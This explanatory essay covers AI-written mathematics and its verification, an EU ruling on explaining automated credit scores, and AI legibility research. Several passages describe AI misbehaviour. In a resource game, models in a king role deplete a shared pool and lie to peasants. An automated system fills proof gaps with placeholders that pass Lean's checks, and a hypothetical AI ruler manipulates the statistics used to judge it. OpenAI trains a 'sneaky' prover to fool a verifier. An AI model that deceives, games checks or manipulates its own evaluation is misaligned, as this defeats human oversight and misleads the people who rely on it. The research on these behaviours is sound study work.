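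Still, the harmful requests came from the same list whoever was asking, so a difference in comprehension is an unlikely explanation. The behaviour also nearly disappeared in GPT-5 when Vijjini and colleagues described it in the instructions and told the model not to show it, with compliance with harmful requests falling below 0.5% for both roles. The same instruction had much less effect on small open models.

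*Belief in Authority* (2026) found that role labels influenced discussions between models even when the content was held constant. Models in authoritative roles kept to their positions while the others gradually gave way. Roles whose authority rested on expertise or admiration had more influence than roles whose authority came only from holding an office. So a reputation for ability can sway a model whether or not the reputation is deserved.

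### Bosses, kings and a shared pool

In these conversations, rank was only a label. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one model real power over a resource that four models shared. The design follows *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment with people. The pool starts at $120, and each player can take up to $30 a round for 12 rounds. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool collapses for good. The players can therefore take $60 a round together, or $15 each, without shrinking a full pool.

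Each player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four players leave in the pool. A player who takes another $3 earns $1 more from taking but loses 75 cents from its share of the pool, a net gain of 25 cents in that round. Each of the other three players loses 75 cents. Every player therefore has an incentive to take more, although they all earn more if the pool lasts.

Borah compared four versions:

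- Four equal citizens choose at the same time.
- A boss chooses last, after seeing what three workers took, but has the same $30 limit.
- A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains.
- A king with the same rights announces the size of the pool beforehand, and may lie to the three peasants, who see only the announcement.

The survival rate is the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Averaged over eleven models, it was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal citizens, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. Six of the models show how much the results varied:

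| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these collapses happened even though the models understood the rules. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, but its pool collapsed within one or two rounds in every game with a king. All six models also correctly answered at least 92% of questions about whether restraint would earn more over several rounds. Restraint would have earned the king more, since emptying the pool at once yields at most $40, while GPT-4o-mini's equal citizens averaged about $258 each over the whole game. The king behaved like Thompson's impatient AI, which plunders people instead of taxing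 them.

Recognizing the king's lies did not help the peasants either. o4-mini identified every false announcement in a test, but its pool still collapsed in all five games with a king who could lie. Peasants in this game cannot negotiate, punish the king or form a coalition, so those who recognize a lie can do little about it.

Neither study provides much evidence about gaps in ability, because both varied only assigned status. Calling a model a principal does not make it reason better than the teacher it talks to. In Borah's games, a single model played all four roles, so the peasants were as capable as their king. Putting a strong model and a weak one in the same game, then swapping their roles, would show how much of the king's advantage comes from ability and how much from the right to take what is left.

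## AI-written proofs that mathematicians must decide whether to accept

Unlike the researchers who tested small language models, mathematicians who receive an AI-written solution to an open problem don't already know the right answer. In 2026, AI models settled many problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, so people often had to decide whether to accept an argument that they could not have found and did not yet understand. They can often accept such an argument with great confidence, because some are easy to check by hand and computers can check many of the others.

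### Checking the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant is a formula built from a map's derivatives, and wherever it is not zero, nearby inputs have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then inputs that are far apart also have different outputs, and another polynomial map recovers the inputs from the outputs.

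The conjecture is easy to prove for one variable. The determinant is then the derivative, and a polynomial whose derivative is a constant a must have the form ax + b, which we can solve for x. The conjecture is still open for two variables and false for three or more. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026 in a social media post that Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes in its title. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, and confirms the counterexample with a proof-checking program called Isabelle.

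The mathematician Terence Tao sets out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. With u = 1 + xy and v = 4 + 3xy, it turns (x, y, z) into

(u³z + y²uv, y + 3xu²z + 3xy²v, 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

To confirm that this refutes the conjecture, a reader must check that two different inputs have the same output and that the determinant is a nonzero constant. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term vanishes except u³z, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both u and v equal −1/2, and the three outputs are

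- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody who sees only that output can tell which of the three inputs produced it. Checking the determinant takes nine derivatives and some careful algebra. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2.

Tao calls this an extremely quick verification of what looks like "a massive miracle". For a general map of this degree, the determinant can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one (the post gives 1,299, apparently a slip), and all of them must be zero. The map's three formulas have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Checking the map gives no hint of how anyone could have found it.

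### How Lean checks a proof

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. As Yang Liang (2026) explains it in a Chinese-language report for DoNews, even extreme focusing can last only briefly, so waves are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at the worst one. A single counterexample would refute the conjecture, but proving it requires an argument that covers every possible wave, which a few calculations cannot provide.

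Human mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI obtained an AI-written proof for every dimension, built around a new auxiliary equation. By the next day it also had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Checking a proof in Lean works as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, where every term has an exact definition.
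2. A person or an AI model writes a proof, which Lean expands into elementary steps.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

As in an interactive proof, it doesn't matter whether the prover is honest or competent, because a false step fails the check whoever wrote it. People have to trust the kernel, the program that checks the proof, instead of the prover, and they can recheck the proof with a second, independent kernel.

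A person still has some checking to do, as the software company noze explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The proof should not rely on assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones or contain the word "sorry", which Lean's users write in place of a step they have not yet proved. A computer can search for both problems. It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper's title.

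### True theorems that miss the point

A correct proof can establish the wrong thing. Take the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. One could state the theorem formally like this:

*For every odd n > 5 there are numbers p, q and r such that (p, q and r are all prime) **and** (p + q + r = n).*

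Now suppose that whoever writes it in Lean makes one small mistake:

*For every odd n > 5 there are numbers p, q and r such that (p, q and r are all prime) **implies** (p + q + r = n).*

In logic, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false, so one can choose p = q = r = 4 for every n. Since 4 is not prime, the implication holds whatever the sum. This second statement is true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it a few lines long, but it has nothing to do with sums of primes. noze calls the result of such a mistranslation "a theorem that is true and off target" and points out that it causes no visible failure.

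Mistakes in research can be harder to spot. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to put the disproof into Lean. In one, the libraries lacked the number theory the argument needed, and an automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. In the other, a different team completed a formal version by assuming the two deepest results the disproof relied on. Assuming established theorems is fine, but a reader who overlooks the assumptions will think Lean has checked more than it has.

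Reading statements becomes a bottleneck when AI produces proofs in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Another AI model could compare them, but mathematicians would then be relying on that model's judgement as well as on Lean's kernel. To make the comparison themselves, they need to understand what the theorem claims, but not why it is true.

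### From a checked proof to an understood one

Lean proofs are usually a poor way to learn why a theorem is true, because they spell out much that people find obvious. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of an elegant textbook proof about randomised algorithms. The proof relies on the fact that a computer can quickly compare strings of bits and combine the results. Fortnow had earlier explained the proof without mentioning this step, but it is very complicated to formalise. Another step needs n^k/2^n to be less than 1, which fails for some short inputs. When k = 2 and n = 3, it is 9/8, so a Lean proof needs a separate argument for cases that people ignore.

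The ordinary-language version may not be much clearer. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the complexity theorist Henry Yuen complains that an AI-written paper in Yuen's field explains routine preliminaries at length but introduces its most important idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. The paper had a Lean proof, but Yuen writes that it "doesn't give me any understanding".

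Tao calls the post about the Jacobian map a "digestion" because it reconstructs the map from simpler ideas, using a geometric explanation that emerged after the announcement. It begins by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors, any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic, so the original pair cannot be determined from the product alone. But someone who already knows the pair approximately can tell which factor is which, as long as the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common.

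This is the combination that the conjecture ruled out, in which nearby inputs have different outputs but distant ones can share an output. It also explains the three inputs in the check above. They correspond to the three ways of picking one linear factor from the cubic

t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

The remaining difficulty is that the conjecture concerns lists of three numbers, but a linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them. Tao imposes two equations on the five, which leaves a three-dimensional space. For a suitable choice of equations, polynomial formulas can turn this space into ordinary three-dimensional space, though there is no obvious reason why they should be able to. Tao verifies by calculation that they can, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

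So even a very good explanation can leave something unexplained. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gives a less complete explanation than Tao's. It uses some simple properties to derive which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients, which Tao's construction does produce. Tao also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, so AI can help people understand results as well as find them.

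Computer scientists simplified another AI proof within days. The 3-SAT problem gives n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions involving three of them at a time. It asks whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that for some fixed c greater than 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that this is false. Apart from less important factors, its algorithm takes

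2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The quantity that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any c, but it does so extremely slowly. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 of them. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who wants to cite the exact running time has to know which one Lean has checked.

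By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted simpler proofs that did not achieve the best running time. Fortnow had not verified the original proof but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false, and he advised anyone who wanted to understand the argument to start with O'Donnell's version. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave a still simpler proof. Experts quickly worked out that the result leads to a faster simulation of some theoretical machines but gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

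OpenAI now deliberately leaves part of this work to others. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes its AI-written manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand them. For the 3-SAT result, it recruited Ryan Williams, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi. Impagliazzo and Paturi had introduced the hypothesis that the proof refutes.

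### Authors who have to explain their papers

Most AI-written papers will not attract Tao or a team of shepherds to explain them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wants authors to explain their work themselves. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. The public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

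The organisers therefore limit each author to five papers, publish all submissions with the authors' names, and require a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk. Authors must appear on screen and should cover the main ideas, the difficulties and how they overcame them. The written paper must still contain every proof, and under the call for papers the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review.

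The rules are somewhat inconsistent about how much the video matters. Under the policy document, reviewers mainly evaluate the paper, but the video instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct and important theorem could therefore be rejected because nobody explained it well. This makes sense for a conference, where people come to learn from one another, but it would be a strange way to decide whether a theorem is true.

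A recorded talk is also a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an AI-written script and no one can interrupt to ask why a step works or what happens if an assumption fails. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but asking them about 1,665 papers would take a lot of time. The organisers call the rules experiments and plan to revise them.

### Is a certificate enough?

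The best reason to accept certified results without an explanation is that human checking is unreliable too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that nobody had fully understood and whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Mathematicians had relied on the theorem anyway. The ternary Goldbach proof, whose first version had problems that Helfgott later tried to fix, has now been formally verified too.

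Formal checking has also become much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours. If a proof can be formally checked almost at once, waiting for an explanation before using the theorem may just delay research. For example, someone trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions can stop once they know it is false, even if they don't know why.

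Many mathematicians object to treating a certificate as sufficient grounds for accepting a proof. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study received more than 600 replies to its survey of the field. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), defend the norm that authors should understand, check and take responsibility for their arguments. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI did not stop, but *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the recommendations with shaping how it released its October results. *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a Harvard meeting of 32 mathematicians, takes a middle position, recommending that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts guide the building of formal libraries.

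Park puts the objection most sharply: "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." People who understand a proof can extend it, teach it and notice where else its ideas apply. But if the question is only whether a theorem is true, the certificate seems to be better evidence than a referee's approval, because the kernel checks every step and a referee may miss a gap on page 300.

But someone has to read the formal statement, and people learn to do that well largely by studying proofs. If fewer people learn to follow proofs, fewer may be able to notice an "implies" where there should be an "and". Park argues that formal verification consumes human expertise rather than replacing it. Nobody has measured how quickly that expertise would decline, or how well AI could make up for the loss.

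Park also wants AI systems to state their main claims in machine-checkable form when they give advice on important decisions. This would help where such a form exists, though a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Mathematicians can at least compare a formal statement with precise definitions. For a claim such as "this applicant is a bad credit risk", people would first have to agree on what it means.

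## An automated credit refusal and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her a bad credit risk. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's creditworthiness. Her attempts to find out how it worked led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union on what companies must explain under European law. The judgment entitles her to an explanation she can understand, but gives her only limited means of checking that the explanation is true.

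### The customer whose score looked good

The customer, known as CK, complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its decision. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. It had already sent her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data counted equally towards it. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the firm in October 2019, but even after the ruling became final, the firm disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the firm had done enough.

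CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the firm should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data the firm had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the firm gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

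The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

She had good reason to want a check. The score that Dun & Bradstreet sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. She could have fully understood the firm's explanation and still not known why the operator turned her down.

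### What an explanation must contain

The case turned on four provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

- Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented.
- Article 22(3) lets people in those two situations ask for a human to intervene, put their point of view and contest the decision.
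- Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".
- Article 12(1) requires companies to give such information in a concise and intelligible form, in plain language.

Dun & Bradstreet did not itself refuse CK, but that does not exempt it from these rules. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

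The word "meaningful" was somewhat difficult to interpret because its equivalents differ between EU languages, and every version of the regulation is equally binding. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information and the Polish for important information, while the English and German words also suggest that people should be able to understand the information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data.

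Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, since neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used and how it used them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

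So the formula on the expert's list would not have been an adequate explanation by itself. A formula is harder to understand than a short explanation in ordinary words, but it is easier to test, because anyone with the formula, the data and a calculator can recompute the score and see whether it matches. Similarly, a computer can check a Lean proof that few people would want to read.

Under the ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, CK can ask for the profile that the operator received and for an explanation of why it differed from the score she saw. She can also check that the data about her are correct. These rights do not let her confirm that the firm applied the principles it describes.

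A public authority is better placed to do that. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must instead show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Vienna court had also asked whether an authority could use this access to check the company's account for accuracy. The Court's answer covers only the weighing of interests, but an authority that holds the formula could also run the calculation and check the account on CK's behalf.

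### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring.

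It differs from the GDPR right in who has to explain and when. The duty falls on the deployer, the business that uses the system, so CK could ask the phone operator instead of pursuing the firm that produced the score. The duty also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. A bank could therefore owe an applicant an explanation even if a clerk considered the score before refusing the loan.

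However, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc predicts that the GDPR will therefore limit its practical effect. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must let consumers challenge a decision effectively.

Nobody can make much use of Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the right covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the classification rules for credit scoring and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides on the delay when it was still a proposal,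 says that Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect because no system yet counts as high-risk. In late 2026, a rejected borrower therefore has to rely on the GDPR.

Some borrowers may wait longer, because the amended Act covers systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps using an old scoring system unchanged appears to owe no explanation under the AI Act, even in 2028. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, even if their design doesn't change.

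### Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

The Court's suggestion about changes in a person's data describes what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations with the GDPR in mind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). These explanations are appealing because applicants can use them without seeing or understanding the model.

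Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 15 on this rule:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments scores 15 − 4 = 11, four points too few. Several changes would close the gap exactly:

| Change | Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| Income only | 38 | 2 | 15 |
| Missed payments only | 30 | 0 | 15 |
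| Some of each | 34 | 1 | 15 |

To choose among them, a program usually looks for the smallest change that succeeds. If x is the applicant's data and x′ the altered data, it solves

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 15

The answer depends on how the program measures the size of a change. If a thousand of income and one missed payment each count as one unit, then raising her income is a change of 8 units, the mixed change is 5 and having no missed payments is 2. The explanation she receives will therefore be that she would have passed with no missed payments.

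That is true, but she can't go back and make the payments. Advice on what a person can do to reverse a decision is called recourse, and the program has to exclude impossible changes to provide it. Here that leaves an income of 38. If the lender ignores missed payments after two years, she could also wait.

The impossible counterfactual may still help her contest the decision. If she has never missed a payment, she can tell from "you would have passed with no missed payments" that her file contains an error. She could not tell this from "you would have passed with an income of 38". The Court regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of the GDPR right, and an explanation can serve that purpose even if it doesn't offer her any way to get the loan.

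A lender can also conceal part of its rule by giving a true counterfactual. Suppose the rule deducts four points for living in a certain district. An applicant from that district with an income of 38 and two missed payments also scores 11, and the lender can truthfully tell him that he needs to earn 8 thousand more. He will not learn that he would also have passed at another address, which might have been his best ground for a complaint. The Court's requirement that people understand which of their data were used would help him, unless companies can meet it with a single well-chosen counterfactual.

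However, a lender that answers too many such questions reveals its rule. An income of 38 with two missed payments and an income of 30 with none both lie exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval. Anyone who knows that the boundary is a straight line can work out from these two points that approval requires an income of at least 30 plus 4 for every missed payment. Real scoring models have many more factors and are often nonlinear, so copying one would take far more questions, but the conflict with trade secrecy is the same.

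### When following the advice doesn't work

Suppose the applicant tries to raise her income to 38. She may succeed and still be refused the loan, because the change affects something else in the formula. If she takes a better-paid job in another city and misses a payment during the move, her score is 19 − 6 = 13. The counterfactual assumed that her income could rise while everything else stayed the same. To give reliable advice, the lender would need to know how the factors affect one another in her life, and its scoring rule doesn't contain that information.

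The lender may also change the rule before she gets there. An income of 38 with two missed payments is no longer enough if the lender raises the pass mark to 17, or if it keeps the pass mark at 15 but deducts three points for each missed payment. Fuller wanted rulers to hold their laws steady long enough for people to act on them, and the same concern applies here. But lenders have legitimate reasons to update a rule, for example when the economy worsens or when applicants learn to inflate the incomes they report.

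She could protect herself by raising her income by 12 thousand instead of 8, to 42 thousand. She would then pass despite one more missed payment, a pass mark of 17 or the heavier penalty, but not if two of these happened together. Alternatively, the lender could promise to apply the old rule to her for a period, perhaps a year. This would give her a reason to make the effort without requiring the extra income, much as Gaddafi wanted assurances before he dismantled his weapons programme.

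### Do explanations help people judge AI advice?

A bank clerk who sees a score with reasons attached has to decide whether to trust the score. In experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to accept an AI model's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explaining an AI model's advice helps people make better decisions. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. A model about as accurate as they were gave them advice, in some conditions with explanations. People with advice sometimes did better than either people or the model alone. Explanations did not add to this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

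An invented example shows why this need not improve accuracy. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 reviews and gets 80 right. Without explanations, readers accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves a reader with the right one, so readers get 72 + 10 = 82 right. If explanations make readers trust the model more and raise the two acceptance rates to 95% and 75%, the total falls to 76 + 5 = 81.

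Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better, as one would expect if people cannot reliably tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly involved much weaker models than today's.

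Explanations can help when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much they could earn by being right. Tracing a drawn route is much quicker than finding one, so people with a difficult maze have good reason to use the drawing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make checking easy enough.

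Explanations of credit scores are mostly of this less helpful kind. A clerk who reads that two missed payments lowered a score can look up whether the applicant missed them. But that does not settle whether the applicant would repay the loan, which is what the score is supposed to predict. Training a model to write for weaker checkers might produce clearer reasons, but the clerk would still lack the evidence to test the prediction.

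### Authority that people cannot assess

CK's score was hard to understand because a company kept the scoring method secret. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this problem opacity and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so disclosure would have made it understandable, but its developer treated the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court still let judges consult it when sentencing, but required that they receive warnings about its limitations.

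Disclosure would not help with a ruler whose thinking is beyond human abilities. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI system with limited legal authority, for instance to check compliance with treaties. Human institutions can override it and must renew its mandate periodically, and it sincerely tries to do its job. Even under these favourable assumptions, Rost argues, people would lose three protections at once:

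- The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its reasons are accessible to all citizens. People who can't follow the reasons can't judge whether they are acceptable.
- Officials who hold the system accountable would have to evaluate its answers to their questions, which they may not understand.
- For the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are free only if they can effectively contest what those in power do to them. They can hardly contest a decision if they cannot tell what is wrong with it.

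With human institutions, one protection can often make up for the lack of another. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can see whether it meets its inflation target, question its governor with the help of their own economists, and appoint someone else. In Rost's case, all three protections depend on the same ability to evaluate the ruler independently, so they all fail when that ability is lost.

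One reply is that people could obey because the results are good. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, citizens need to know only that the ruler's directives have worked. They don't have to understand its reasoning, just as a patient doesn't have to understand pharmacology. Rost considers this defence the strongest case for AI government, but sees two difficulties in judging the ruler's record. An AI ruler would change society so much that nobody could easily tell how things would have gone without it. It could also foresee which statistics people would use to judge it, and influence those statistics. Citizens might then need the abilities they lack in order to tell whether the statistics still measured what people cared about.

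The first difficulty arises even with an ordinary credit score. A lender learns whether approved customers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 applicants and 57 of them repay. This 95% repayment rate doesn't show that the scoring rule works, because if 38 of the 40 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the rule did no better than choosing applicants at random. The lender could find this out by approving a few rejected applicants at random, but a society cannot easily run the same test on its government.

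Another objection is that superior knowledge does not give someone a right to rule, even if the results are good. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows exactly which tablets a patient needs still has no right to force her to take them. The patient can accept the doctor's advice for its results and keep the power to refuse it. Rost worries that citizens might not keep that power in practice, however clearly the law gave it to them.

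The argument is weaker where it assumes that reasons will normally be incomprehensible. Rost reasons that a system whose advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways they can follow. But a system can justify an answer without retracing how it found it. An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and a student can check it by hand in an afternoon without knowing how the model found it. A superintelligent ruler might likewise discover policies in ways nobody can follow and still defend them with evidence that people can assess. How often it could do so would depend on the subject, since no calculation can establish, for example, that a pension reform will still be working in fifty years.

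Critics might also say that the test guarantees Rost's conclusion, since it requires citizens to understand their rulers' reasons, and a ruler they cannot understand will obviously fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same framework, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. This shows that the framework can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent institution could pass. Rost accepts that a more permissive theory would need some other basis for legitimacy, perhaps outcomes alone.

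Rost suggests dividing such authority among several AI systems that check one another and restricting it to matters where people can judge the outcome. The restriction could exclude the problems people most want help with, since those may be the ones whose outcomes they find hardest to judge.

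## Training a strong model to write for a weaker checker

Unlike the system that produces the reasons for a credit score, the strong language model in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was trained to be easy to check. Researchers at OpenAI taught it to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. People judged the new solutions about as accurately as those the model wrote before the training, but the model solved fewer problems than it did when trained only to be correct.

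### Correct but unreadable

Developers often improve a model's mathematics by letting it attempt many problems and rewarding it whenever its final answer is right. The reward does not depend on the working, so this training does not discourage confusing solutions. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way, it began to solve each question several ways within one solution. Its text later became largely unintelligible, although its answers were still correct.

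To measure the effect, OpenAI gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. According to the company's shorter account, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the highly trained model as on solutions from a less trained one. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

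### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define a checkable prover by two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it.

A verifier needs both, just as a sensing function has to be both safe and viable.

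"Of the same kind" means from the same family of models, with a similar size, design and training. The restriction fits the practical question of whether people can trust a particular sort of system, rather than whether they could resist every conceivable deceiver. Neural networks cannot meet either condition perfectly, so the experiment aims for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool with limited effort.

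### The training loop

The problems came from GSM, a set of grade-school word problems, which the researchers enlarged with 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated. The prover and the verifier were both versions of GPT-4, but the prover's initial training had used about 1,000 times as much computing power. Each trained on its own half of the problems, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier studies equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
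2. The prover receives problems together with a role. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

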